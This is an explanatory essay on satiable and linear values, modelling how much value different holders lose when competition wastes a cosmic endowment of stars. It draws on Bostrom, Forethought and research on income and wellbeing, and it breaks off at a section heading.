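# Satiable and Linear Values: What Competitive Waste of Resources Really Costs

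## What are satiable values, linear values and competitive dissipation?

A satiable value comes close to its maximum with a small part of the resources at stake. A linear value doubles whenever the resources devoted to it double. The distinction comes from work on the very long-run future, in which a civilisation that began on Earth might spread to other galaxies and rivals might divide the matter and energy there among themselves. Competitive dissipation is the part of those resources that the rivals use up in competing with one another. How much that loss matters depends largely on whether one's values are satiable or linear.

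Suppose two people each own a galaxy like the Milky Way, to which *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) assigns about 250 billion stars. They fight, and each loses 90% of what they had. One of them wants a long and comfortable life for herself, her family and her friends. Her remaining 25 billion stars, roughly three for every human now alive, are enough for everything she had planned. The other wants the universe to contain as many happy minds as possible. They agree on every fact about the war, but only he cares about the loss, because nine tenths of the minds he would have created will now never exist.

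### Where the distinction comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the contrast in an interview with Adam Ford in March 2025. A good life for oneself and one's children is an aim that a limited amount of resources can satisfy. Someone who wants ever more paperclips, or ever more happy minds, can always use another galaxy. (The paperclips are a stock example from writing on AI: a system whose only goal is to make as many of them as it can.)

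Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) make an earlier and longer version of this argument, about public policy, in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They suppose that AI systems far more capable than humans multiply the world economy many times over. Under the heading "Cornucopia", they argue that a small fraction of output would then almost fully satisfy many values with diminishing returns, where each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before. Their example is an income of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth, at a cost of 5% of world output. With the population of 2018, this would take an economy of about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times that of 2017, depending on how one converts currencies. That is about six doublings. At the past century's pace, with output per person doubling every 35 years, the world would get there in about two centuries without using resources from beyond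 the solar system.

Growth on that scale changes which differences in generosity matter. A poor state that gives 0.1% of its output in foreign aid achieves little more than one that gives nothing. If a state is so rich that 0.1% would buy everybody in the world an excellent life, giving 0.1% instead of nothing does nearly all the good, and raising the share to 10% may add very little. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematician's symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. They limit the idea to values that have a little support, face no direct opposition, and compete with stronger values only for resources. A wish that nobody anywhere should keep slaves might take almost no matter or energy to satisfy, but it doesn't meet this condition if somebody powerful wants slaves.

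The vocabulary is older than the policy paper. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) described some parts of human values as highly "resource-satiable" and gave hedonistic utilitarianism, the moral theory that counts only happiness and suffering, as an example of the opposite. On that theory, one more happy mind adds the same value whether ten such minds already exist or ten billion. For the idea of satiability, Bostrom cited *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010), which had suggested building AI systems whose demands could be satiated with few resources. Shulman reasoned that whether an AI system attacks depends on how much it expects to gain from aggression compared with cooperation, so a system that cooperation can nearly satisfy has little reason to attack.

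A calculation in Bostrom's 2014 paper also illustrates the point. He imagines a paperclip-making AI with 10^11 galaxies, to which its designers have added a weak second goal that it can advance only by bargaining with AI systems elsewhere. He estimates that it would give up 10^9 galaxies for a one-point gain on a hundred-point scale for that goal. He then assumes that the other systems capture only 1% of this surplus, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1% of the influence. That leaves a thousand galaxies for the exclusive benefit of humans. However, with the weight he chose, a one-point gain raises the system's total utility by 0.1%, so by his own formula it would give up only about 10^8 galaxies. The answer should therefore be nearer a hundred galaxies, though a person with satiable values has no reason to care about the 90% reduction.

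### A range, and no measure of selfishness

Few values are purely satiable or purely linear. A diminishing value gains less from each further unit of resources but need not have a maximum. For example, someone might think that every tenfold increase in resources makes the future better by the same amount. They would always want more, but would see losing 90% of a galaxy as reversing just one of many such increases.

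The saturation level of a satiable value, k, is the amount of resources at which the value reaches half its maximum. A value counts as satiable only if k is small compared with what is at stake, so the same value can be satiable in one situation and nearly linear in another. A person whose k is a million dollars will behave almost linearly in a dispute over ten thousand dollars, since each extra thousand helps her nearly as much as the last, but she will be highly satiable in a dispute over a galaxy. For the same reason, a bounded moral view, which sets an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be, is not automatically satiable. If the limit is so high that all the reachable galaxies together would not bring the world near it, the view is linear for practical purposes.

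One person can also have several kinds of values at once. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares mostly about consumers who like meat and only a little about animals. In a poor economy, she permits factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. Once the economy is wealthy enough, she begins to legislate against it. Her values are the same as before, but acting on her small concern for animals has become affordable.

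The terms describe how value responds to resources, not how selfish a person is. An egoist who wants the universe to hold as many copies of himself as possible has linear values, and so does a utilitarian who wants as many happy strangers as possible. A philanthropist who wants to end poverty among the people now alive has a satiable value. Bostrom and colleagues expect a cornucopia to provide for many similar aims, from basic welfare for every human to aesthetic and sentimental projects. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, sorts values by the location of the resources they concern, with "mundane" values needing nearby resources and "exotic" values needing distant ones. The two classifications will often agree, since people who need few resources can usually find them nearby, but a wish to leave one particular distant galaxy untouched would be exotic and satiable.

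### The size of the cosmic endowment

The cosmic endowment, R, is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use. Bostrom and colleagues put it at 10^18 to 10^20 stars. They assume that the observable universe contains no other intelligent civilisation, and that ours could build self-replicating probes that cross the space between galaxies at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light and build further probes from whatever they find on arrival.

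The underlying calculation is Armstrong and Sandberg's. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies away faster than a slow probe can approach them, so the number of reachable galaxies depends heavily on the probe's speed. Armstrong and Sandberg get about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. By their figures, energy is not a great obstacle. If the working part of each probe weighs 30 grams, a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could power the launches to every reachable galaxy in six hours or less. With a 500-tonne payload, the slowest of their designs takes about 11,400 years, which is still brief on a cosmic scale.

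Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that nothing sent from Earth today, not even light, can ever affect a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies visible today lie within that distance, and the number keeps shrinking. His result depends on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and he warns that this is not settled science.

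Star counts vary widely. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives about 4 × 10^20, while *A Map of the Universe* says radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21. As an illustration, giving every galaxy in Armstrong and Sandberg's table as many stars as the Milky Way yields a total of 3 × 10^19 to 10^21, so the range of 10^18 to 10^20 must be based on a smaller average galaxy. Aliens could lower all of these numbers. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) finds that almost any plausible sighting of another civilisation expanding across the cosmos would mean some limit on humanity's own expansion.

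The exact number of stars matters little for the question of waste. Even the lowest figure, 10^18, comes to more than a hundred million stars for each person now alive, which is far above any saturation level that a comfortable life could require. Someone with linear values who loses a tenth of the endowment loses a tenth of the achievable value, whatever the endowment's size. The number does determine how much a linear view has at stake in absolute terms. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the endowment could support about 10^35 biological human lives, or at least 10^58 human minds running on computers. Most of these would exist only after very long delays, so the estimate matters mainly to people who do not discount the distant future.

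### Waste, transfer and misuse

A holder is any person, group, state or AI system that controls resources and has values about their use. Its share, s, is the fraction of the endowment it controls before waste. The dissipation rate, d, is the fraction of resources that competition uses up without serving any holder's goals. For example, if waste reduces every holder's resources by the same proportion and the dissipation rate is 20%, a holder with a share of one half has 40% of the endowment left to use.

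The complaint that a rivalry has deprived someone of resources can mean three different things. Suppose that two holders have five galaxies each. If each uses up one galaxy in weapons and damage, the result is waste, because eight remain and two are gone for everybody. If one holder seizes a galaxy from the other without a fight, the result is a transfer, because they now have six and four, and all ten still serve somebody's purposes. If no galaxies are destroyed or seized, but one holder turns her five into paperclips, her neighbour may think this a misuse of half the universe, while she thinks it an excellent use.

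These cases differ in who would gain from a remedy. Both sides would gain from a treaty that stopped the waste, but a treaty that merely reversed the transfer would not suit both, because whoever won the galaxy would have to give it back. Misuse depends on a point of view in a way that waste does not. Bostrom and colleagues draw the same distinction, discussing wasted resources under "efficiency", which concerns the size of the pie, and who gets how much under "allocation". Someone with linear values who cares nothing for his rival's goals may still see little difference between the cases, since in each of them some galaxies are not doing what he wants.

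Actual conflicts, such as wars of conquest, use up some resources and transfer others to the winner. Only the resources used up count toward d. These include weapons that nobody ever fires, if their owner wanted them only for the contest.

The literature uses the word "waste" more loosely. When Bostrom writes that an AI pursuing paperclips would waste humanity's cosmic endowment, he means that the AI would misuse it. In *Astronomical Waste*, an essay on what is lost by delaying technology, he means that stars are giving off energy that nobody is there to use. Neither loss requires a rival.

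Under divided power, also called pluralism or a multipolar outcome, several rival holders with different values each keep a share of the resources. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses this possibility as one of two general arguments against the view that nearly all possible futures are either superb or close to worthless. Under concentrated power, one holder decides how to use all or nearly all of the resources. This leaves no competition to waste them, but everyone else has to live with whatever they regard as misuse, across the whole endowment.

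Power can, however, be divided without much waste. Bostrom uses "singleton" for any world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can fend off every threat to its supremacy. A singleton might impose one plan on every galaxy, or it might only police the borders and let each holder of territory do as it likes within its own. The second arrangement divides power over the use of resources, and its dissipation rate could be close to zero.

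## How much value does each kind of holder lose when resources are wasted?

When competition wastes resources, the same dissipation rate can destroy most of the value for one holder and almost none for another. A small model with simple curves and round numbers illustrates the size of this gap. The calculations below come from that model unless they are attributed to a named source.

A holder with a share s of the endowment R controls y = sR. Competition uses up a fraction d of this, so (1 − d)y remains. Let V(x) be the value that the holder gets by putting x resources to their best use, with V(0) = 0. The proportional loss from waste is then

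L = 1 − V((1 − d)y) / V(y).

If waste brings V down from 80 to 60, for example, L is 25%.

### Four value functions

For a linear value, V = x, so y cancels from the numerator and denominator, and L = d whatever the size of the share. *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought's 2025 essay on how hard it is to reach a nearly ideal future, gives an extreme case. Forethought counts 20 billion galaxies within reach, so on a linear view, an ideal society that fills the Milky Way while the other galaxies are put to little use achieves one 20-billionth of what was possible.

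The square root, V = √x, is a common way to represent diminishing returns. Doubling V takes four times the resources. The share cancels here too, so L = 1 − √(1 − d).

With a logarithmic value, V = ln(1 + x/k), returns diminish faster. Once x is well above k, every tenfold increase adds about the same amount. The curve has no maximum, so k only sets the scale in this formula. Wasting a fraction d of resources y lowers the value by ln(1 + y/k) − ln(1 + (1 − d)y/k). If the remaining resources are still far above k, the 1s are negligible and the difference is about −ln(1 − d). Dividing by the original value gives the fraction of value lost, L ≈ −ln(1 − d)/ln(y/k).

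The last curve, V = x/(x + k), saturates. It climbs towards 1 without reaching it and equals one half when x = k, as the definition of the saturation level requires. Waste takes the value from y/(y + k) to (1 − d)y/((1 − d)y + k). Dividing the second expression by the first and subtracting the result from 1 leaves

L = dk/((1 − d)y + k).

The numerator is never more than k, and the denominator includes all the resources the holder still has. So a holder left with a million times k loses less than a millionth of the value, however much was wasted.

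Suppose that 10^10 people, somewhat more than are alive today, divide 10^20 stars equally, so that each person gets y = 10^10 stars. The star count is the upper end of the range that Bostrom and colleagues give. Let k be one star, so that the satiable person would be only half satisfied with the Sun's entire output. This makes her quite hard to please, since Armstrong and Sandberg put that output at 3.8 × 10^26 watts, roughly two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The table gives each holder's loss of value at four hypothetical rates of waste.

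| Value function | 10% wasted | 50% wasted | 99% wasted | 99.9999% wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% | 50% | 99% | 99.9999% |
| Square root | 5% | 29% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Logarithmic | 0.5% | 3% | 20% | 60% |
| Saturating | 1 part in 10^11 | 1 part in 10^10 | 1 part in 10^8 | 1 part in 10^4 |

It takes about 33 halvings to reduce ten billion stars to one. At each halving, the linear holder loses half of the remaining value and the square-root holder loses 29% of it. The logarithmic holder loses the same amount each time, about 3% of the original value, until very little remains. The satiable holder loses almost nothing in the first 29 halvings, and she still has 94% of the maximum value with 16 stars left.

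### Why diminishing is not the same as satiated

A holder whose value grows with the square root of resources has diminishing returns, but still loses 90% of that value in a war that burns 99% of the stars. Most people's values having diminishing returns therefore doesn't show that waste hardly matters to them, because those returns may diminish far too slowly.

The same point limits the cornucopia argument of Bostrom and colleagues, in which a small fraction of a vast output is enough for many values. A square-root value that receives 5% of output reaches only 22% of what the whole output could give it, because √0.05 is about 0.22. With 5% of 10^10 stars, the logarithmic value would reach 87% of what the full amount provides, and the saturating one would fall short by only a few billionths. Bostrom and colleagues limit their claim to reasonable levels of spending, and a value may well flatten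 out within that range. Their argument depends on this flattening, which diminishing returns alone do not guarantee.

What decides the matter is elasticity, the percentage of value that a holder loses for each percent of resources lost. In symbols,

E(x) = x V′(x)/V(x),

where V′(x) is the slope of the value function at x. The linear value has an elasticity of 1 at every level of resources, and the square root has an elasticity of one half. For the logarithmic value it is about 1/ln(x/k), which comes to 0.043 at ten billion stars, so that losing 1% of the stars costs 0.043% of the value. For the saturating value it is k/(x + k), or about one part in 10^10.

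Elasticity can change as resources shrink, and this matters more for large losses than for small ones. The holder keeps exactly (1 − d)^E of the value, where E is now the average elasticity between the starting and remaining amounts, taken on a logarithmic scale so that every halving has equal weight. When 99% of the stars disappear, the logarithmic holder's average elasticity is about 0.048, so he keeps 0.01^0.048, or about 80%, of his value, as in the table.

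Whether a value has an upper limit is a poor guide to its elasticity. Forethought sorts moral views by whether they have a limit and by how the greatest achievable value grows with resources (linearly, faster or slower). It sets aside unbounded views on which value grows more slowly than resources. Forethought considers these less plausible than bounded views and also "fussier", meaning that fewer possible futures come close to the best one. The claim about fussiness can fail for losses from waste. If half of a ten-billion-star share disappears, the logarithmic value loses 3% even though it has no limit, while a bounded value that saturates at a whole galaxy loses 49%. Forethought accepts this about bounded views with very high limits, so the disagreement is only about how to rank the two classes.

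The elasticity can also be above 1. For example, someone's value might grow with the square of resources, perhaps because he wants one vast work of art and cares little for fragments of it. He would lose 75% of the value if half the resources were wasted. Forethought calls such views very implausible and does not pursue them.

Elasticity also determines how much value a holder loses when resources survive but their owner uses them badly. If every star yields only a hundredth of the value it could, a linear holder loses 99%, the same as if 99% of the stars had burned. The satiable holder needs a hundred stars where one would have done, which raises her k from 1 to 100, but with ten billion stars she loses only about one part in 10^8. Forethought makes the general point that someone with a bounded view can compensate for inefficient use through scale, while someone with a linear view cannot.

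### Where waste begins to hurt a satiable holder

Setting L to one half in the saturating formula shows that the satiable holder loses half the value when a fraction k/(y + 2k) of her share remains. When y is far above k, this fraction is very nearly k/y. In the example, she loses half the value only if waste leaves her one star out of ten billion. She loses a tenth of the value only if she is left with nine stars, and a hundredth only if she is left with 99.

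The other holders reach the halfway point much sooner. The linear holder reaches it at 50% waste, the square-root holder at 75%, and the logarithmic holder at 99.999%, when about √(yk) remains, which here is 100,000 stars.

These results depend on the ratio of y to k, and k is the more uncertain of the two. In the next table, the holder always starts with 10^10 stars, while k ranges from the resources of a planet (the sunlight that falls on the Earth, about 5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output) to those of a galaxy (the 250 billion stars of the Milky Way).

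| Saturation level k | Loss at 50% waste | Loss at 99% waste | Part of the share that remains when half the value has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planet's sunlight | 5 parts in 10^20 | 5 parts in 10^18 | 5 parts in 10^20 |
| 1 star | 1 part in 10^10 | 1 part in 10^8 | 1 part in 10^10 |
| 1 million stars | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 million stars | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 galaxy | 49% | 99% | 49% |

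When k, the amount of resources that would half satisfy the holder, rises from a planet to a million stars, it grows by a factor of 2 × 10^15, yet even 99% waste still loses her at most about 1% of the value. Waste matters more when k is close to the amount left after it. If k is 100 million stars, wasting half her share makes little difference to her, but wasting 99% makes a large one. If k is a whole galaxy, her values are practically linear. Her ten billion stars are a twenty-fifth of k, so wasting any fraction of them loses her nearly the same fraction of the value.

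A larger share would make the same person satiable again. If she controlled a tenth of the endowment, 10^19 stars, she would lose less than three millionths of her value even if 99% of those stars were wasted. A holder with modest needs can still lose much of her value if her share is small. Someone with k = 1 star and only a hundred stars loses about half the value when 99% of them are wasted.

Forethought offers a hint of how low k might be. In a table illustrating moral uncertainty, it supposes that a bounded view gives a "common-sense utopia" 0.8 of the value of the best feasible future. This utopia is a happy, free and peaceful society that stays within our solar system. If the saturating curve fits that view, one star yields four fifths of the maximum value, so k is a quarter of a star for the whole civilisation. The 0.8 is an assumption, though it matches the common intuition that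 such a society would be most of the way to an ideal one.

The loss also depends on where the holder starts on the curve. The model assumes that a holder with no resources is at zero, where the curve is steepest. Forethought considers moral views that put an upper limit on the value of the whole universe, including what happens in regions that humanity will never reach. If the universe is very large and contains many civilisations, anything that people from Earth add is a tiny step far along the curve. A short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so these bounded views behave like linear ones, however low the limit, and waste reduces humanity's contribution by nearly the same proportion as its resources.

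If the holder is a group, its saturation level k grows with its membership. A state of a billion people, each with a saturation level of one star, has a saturation level of a billion stars if it shares its resources equally. Its share is also a billion times larger, so the ratio of y to k, and therefore the loss, is the same as for a single citizen. This holds only if the population is fixed. If the state instead creates another citizen for every ten stars it acquires, its total value doubles when its resources double, even though each citizen is satiable, and it loses the full d to waste.

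The very small losses in the tables are not very reliable, because they depend on the choice of curve. The curve x/(x + k) approaches its maximum slowly, and other bounded curves approach theirs faster. If each further star closed half of the remaining gap to the maximum, losing half of ten billion stars would reduce the holder's value by a fraction with more than a billion zeros after the decimal point. Other curves would give larger losses than those in the tables. The threshold is more dependable for curves that flatten quickly above k. With such a curve, the holder loses little until the remaining resources are within a few multiples of k.

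Finally, someone may have both kinds of value. Suppose that 99% of the value a person could get from her full share comes from a satiable wish for a good life (with k at one star), and 1% from a linear wish for as many happy minds as possible. She would lose 0.5% of the total if a war wasted half of her ten billion stars, and 0.99% if it wasted 99% of them. Almost all of the loss would come from the linear part.

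### Comparing one holder's loss with another's

Each percentage so far measures one holder's loss on that holder's own scale. Forethought uses gambles to define such scales. It sets human extinction with no worthy successor at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, so a future worth 0.5 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of each. Similarly, when the square-root holder loses 29% of his value, he considers keeping half of his stars for certain as good as a gamble with a 71% chance of keeping all of them and a 29% chance of having none.

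The holders' curves make no difference when they are choosing only between guaranteed amounts of resources, because all four prefer more stars to fewer. Each would give up anything less than half of their share to prevent a war that was certain to waste half of it. Even the satiable holder would, although she would gain less than one part in 10^10. The curves matter when the holders must weigh resources against something else, such as a risk of losing everything or an aim that resources cannot buy.

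When both holders lose half of their stars, the linear holder loses a larger percentage of his value than the satiable one. This does not show that his loss is greater from a standpoint that counts both people. As Forethought notes, a value function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that one can multiply it by any positive number, and add any constant, without changing the preferences it describes. Setting V(0) = 0 removes the freedom to add a constant, but not the freedom to multiply. The multiplier cancels out of L, which divides one value by another on the same scale, but it does not cancel when one compares the losses of two people.

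How much each holder loses depends heavily on the scale used to compare their values. Suppose both have ten billion stars and waste destroys half of them. The linear holder gets one unit of value from each star, so he loses five billion units. For the satiable holder, set k at one star. If her full share is worth as much to her as his is to him, ten billion units, she loses about one unit. If the first small scrap of resources is worth the same to both, all her stars together are worth at most one unit, and she loses a ten-billionth of that. If one extra star is worth the same to both when they hold their full shares, her stars are worth 10^20 units in total, and she loses ten billion units, twice as much as he does.

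Neither person's preferences rule out the last assumption, though it may seem strained because it values her satisfaction at ten billion times everything he could build. Choosing among the three assumptions requires a moral judgement about how much each person's satisfaction counts, which the model doesn't include.

The same difficulty arises for one person who is unsure which theory of value is right. Forethought discusses someone who divides her confidence equally among three kinds of utilitarianism: one without limits, one with an upper limit on value, and one with limits at both ends. She compares a cautious option, with a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction, with an ambitious option, with a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If the gap between extinction and the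 best feasible future is the same size on all three theories, the cautious option is much better and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. If one instead adjusts the scales so that outcomes vary by the same amount on each theory, the two options are nearly equal. A third method, based on cases where pairs of theories seem to agree, such as how bad a given amount of suffering is, strongly favours the ambitious option.

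Forethought rejects the method that makes percentages directly comparable by equating the gap between extinction and the best future across theories. It argues that around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would have had to cut the unbounded theory's weight to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. In the discussion under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a summary of the essay, MacAskill calls it "a big mistake" to equate the distance from 0 to 100% across theories, and says it seems natural only because of the notation. Forethought tentatively concludes that the gap between extinction and the best future should count for more on the unbounded theory than on the bounded ones.

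It is less clear that this conclusion carries over from theories to people. Someone who is unsure which theory is true has reason to care how much would be at stake if a given theory were true. But when several people divide a universe, we may want to give each of them an equal say. Discovering a billion times more galaxies then need not give a billion times more weight to the person who wants to fill them all. Equating full shares is a defensible rule in that case, and under it the linear holder loses far more. But the rule is a principle of fairness that needs its own argument, because it doesn't follow from the loss formulas.

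## Are people's own preferences satiable?

Most people would probably say that one star's output is more than they could ever use for themselves. The evidence comes from incomes on Earth. Psychologists and economists have compared people's satisfaction and happiness at different incomes, and have inferred from people's choices how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. The results show strongly diminishing returns, but researchers disagree about whether extra income ever stops making people better off, and new technology may create personal wants that present-day studies can't detect. The calculations below are illustrations unless attributed to a named source.

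### Does wellbeing level off as income rises?

Researchers distinguish life satisfaction, which is people's judgement of their lives as a whole, from emotional wellbeing, which is how they feel from day to day.

There is strong evidence against a plateau in life satisfaction as income rises. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) tested the common claim that income stops mattering above some threshold, which other scholars had put between $8,000 and $25,000 a year. It used Gallup polls from 155 countries with over 95% of the world's people. Average life satisfaction was about 0.23 standard deviations higher for each doubling of output per person, and the slope was steeper among countries above $15,000 per person than among those below. When the paper compared richer and poorer households within 98 countries, satisfaction rose faster with each doubling of income above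 $15,000 than below it in 61 countries, and more slowly in the other 37. In a 2007 American poll, the proportion who called themselves very happy rose from 35% of those with household incomes under $10,000 to 100% of those above $500,000, though only eight people were in that top group.

Equal steps for each doubling indicate a logarithmic value. But Stevenson and Wolfers warn that this reading depends on how one converts answers into numbers. Their method assumes that the gap between "very happy" and "pretty happy" is as large as the gap between "pretty happy" and "not too happy". If the first gap is larger, returns diminish more slowly than they appear to.

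The evidence on emotional wellbeing is less clear. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported in 2010 that average happiness stops rising at an income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year, while Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. Killingsworth had used phone prompts to ask 33,391 employed American adults, several times a day, how they felt on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". He and Kahneman reanalysed this data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). They found that average happiness rises by the same amount each time income doubles. Among the least happy 15 to 20% at each income level, however, happiness rose up to $100,000 and then levelled off. Among the happiest, the rise became steeper above $100,000.

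All of these differences are small. On a 100-point scale, median happiness was only about five points higher at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. Killingsworth and colleagues note that a fourfold difference in income has less than a third of the effect of a headache.

The $100,000 threshold was an inflation-adjusted figure from Kahneman's earlier work. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, a reanalysis under the same main title, instead estimated from the data where the slope changes. The best fit put the break between $175,000 and $250,000, and above it happiness stayed flat as income rose, for both happy and unhappy people. This would support a satiable value, but incomes are grouped into 15 brackets, and only three are clearly above the break. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, fitted a flexible curve to the same data and found no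 clear advantage over a straight line. If the curve flattens, it does so only above $200,000, where there are few observations.

Killingsworth (2024) has since compared 33,269 Americans of varied incomes with two wealthy groups of 49 and 2,129 people in *Money and Happiness*. The group of 49 came from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans, and each member was worth more than $125 million, according to Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports average life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7 among people with low incomes and close to 6 among the wealthy. The gap between the wealthy and middle-income groups was nearly three times the gap between the middle-income and low-income groups.

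A logarithmic curve could produce that result. If "low" means $15,000 a year and "middle" means $75,000, the first gap is a fivefold increase in income. A gap three times as large would take three more fivefold increases, to about $9 million a year. That is a plausible income for someone with a fortune of $125 million. If most of the millionaires in the larger group earned much less, their satisfaction rose faster than the logarithm predicts. These results don't refute Bennedsen's plateau, because the wealthy groups answered questions about life satisfaction, not moment-to-moment feelings.

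These studies compare different people at different incomes, so they do not show how more money would affect any one person. In *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, Rohrer and Wenz (2024) point out that the 2023 analysis did not account for any other difference between rich and poor. Lottery winners give a more direct test. Donnelly and colleagues describe a comparison in which 137 people who won an average of about $200,000 had more mental stress in the year of the win, but slightly better psychological wellbeing two years later.

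Money may also matter less outside industrial societies. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* describes communities, many of them Indigenous, whose members have little money but report high life satisfaction, in some cases about as high as in the wealthiest countries. This fits a satiable value with a very low saturation level, at least for life satisfaction. It doesn't show whether these people would turn down more money if offered it.

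### What attitudes to risk reveal

A value function describes what a person wants, and people may want things that do not make them happier. Their choices, especially about risk, are better evidence of what they want. Economists summarise choices about risk in a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. When a person's resources double, the value of one further unit falls by a factor of 2^γ. Someone with a γ of 1 would be indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve her lifetime income. Someone with a γ of 2 would refuse that bet, and would accept a coin toss to double her income only if she stood to lose less than a third of it.

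Value is linear in resources when γ is 0, grows as their square root when γ is one half, and grows as their logarithm when γ is 1. If γ stays above 1 as resources grow, value has an upper limit. The saturating curve x/(x + k), for example, has a γ close to 2 once resources are far above k.

Estimates of relative risk aversion fall on both sides of 1. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for publication bias, they get an average of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. *Duesenberry's Theory of Consumption* (2018) gives a range of 0.7 to 2 for estimates of individuals' risk aversion, and notes that models of asset prices usually assume about 10 or more to match market prices.

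These differences would matter greatly to someone with ten billion stars. If waste destroyed 99% of them, a person whose value follows a power curve with a γ of 0.7 would lose 75% of that value. A person with logarithmic value would lose 20%, and one whose value saturates would lose almost nothing. The range of published estimates for ordinary people therefore includes both people who would lose most of their value and people who would lose very little.

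The estimates would be more useful if γ stayed the same as people grew richer. *Dynamic Estimates Of The Arrow-Pratt Absolute And Relative Risk Aversion Coefficients (2022)* reviews several studies that find it does. In one of them, Sahm asked people whether they would take jobs that could cut their lifetime income by a fifth, a half or three quarters, and their answers did not depend on changes in their wealth. However, *Duesenberry's Theory of Consumption* cites work in which people put a larger share of their money into risky assets as their wealth grows, as they would if γ were falling. If γ does fall as people grow richer, a person whose γ is 2 today could have a value with no upper limit, provided that γ eventually drops below 1 and stays there.

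### From incomes to galaxies

Incomes from $15,000 to $500,000 span about five doublings, and the wealthy groups may add four or five more. The output of ten billion stars is 64 doublings above all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and no one alive controls even that much sunlight. So a curve that fits well over ten doublings may have any shape over those 64.

Surveys cannot settle the matter either, because their scales have a maximum score. In the data of Killingsworth and colleagues, wellbeing rises five points between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, or about 1.2 points per doubling. At that rate, someone who was halfway up the scale at $250,000 would reach the maximum of 100 after some 41 further doublings, with an income a few thousand times the output of the world economy in 2017. That is still far less than one star could provide. Above that income, someone whose wellbeing kept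 rising would report the same score as someone whose wellbeing had stopped rising.

Killingsworth and colleagues blame a similar problem for the plateau in Kahneman's earlier study. That study asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and people with high incomes averaged 89% of a perfect score on positive feelings. The questions could separate unhappy people from the rest, but not happy people from very happy ones.

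*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) extrapolates from the logarithmic relationship between income and wellbeing. It suggests that old civilisations may have no incentive to settle whole galaxies, because material resources bring them less and less benefit, and that this could be why we see no sign of them. But a logarithmic value never stops rising, so another galaxy would still bring some benefit. That benefit may be small, but on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, so is the energy needed to launch the probes. The suggestion therefore works only if the value flattens completely or if settling another galaxy has drawbacks that outweigh the shrinking benefit.

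### The desire to have more than others

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into those we feel whatever other people have, and those we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above others. He expected economic growth to satisfy the first kind before long, but wrote that the desire for superiority may be insatiable, because it rises with the general standard of living. Bostrom takes up this distinction in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved humanity's practical problems. He treats the desire for relative standing as one reason people might go on striving however rich they became.

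Some evidence suggests that people care about their rank. *Income and Well-Being* (Yu and Chen, 2016) studied 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. Higher absolute and relative incomes were both associated with fewer negative emotions, but only higher relative income was associated with more positive ones. *Where do I rank?* (2021) describes an internet experiment in which people learned their true position in the income distribution. Those who learned that they ranked higher tended to report greater happiness, except for people with a prosocial disposition. The experiment found an effect on life satisfaction only among men, the young and the educated.

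If relative standing explains part of the link between income and wellbeing, comparisons within a country exaggerate how much extra resources would improve someone's wellbeing if their neighbours received them too. Relative standing probably doesn't explain the whole link, though. Stevenson and Wolfers found that average satisfaction is higher in richer countries, which would not happen if people's incomes mattered only relative to those of their compatriots.

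A purely relative want may be insatiable, but waste that destroys the same share of every rival's resources does not make it less satisfied. Suppose a woman cares only about the ratio of her resources to her neighbour's. If she has 30 galaxies and he has 10, the ratio is three. After a war that destroys 90% of each one's galaxies, she has three and he has one, so the ratio is still three. In general, a dissipation rate of d multiplies both holdings by 1 − d, which cancels in the ratio, so she loses no value. She also loses no value if she cares only about being the richest, because equal proportional losses leave the ranking unchanged.

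Unequal waste can leave her better or worse off by her own standard. If she loses half of her 30 galaxies while he keeps all ten, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. If she loses half and he loses eight of his ten, it rises to 7.5. Waste also doesn't cancel out if she compares herself with someone it doesn't affect, such as herself before the war.

### Technology that could make personal wants linear

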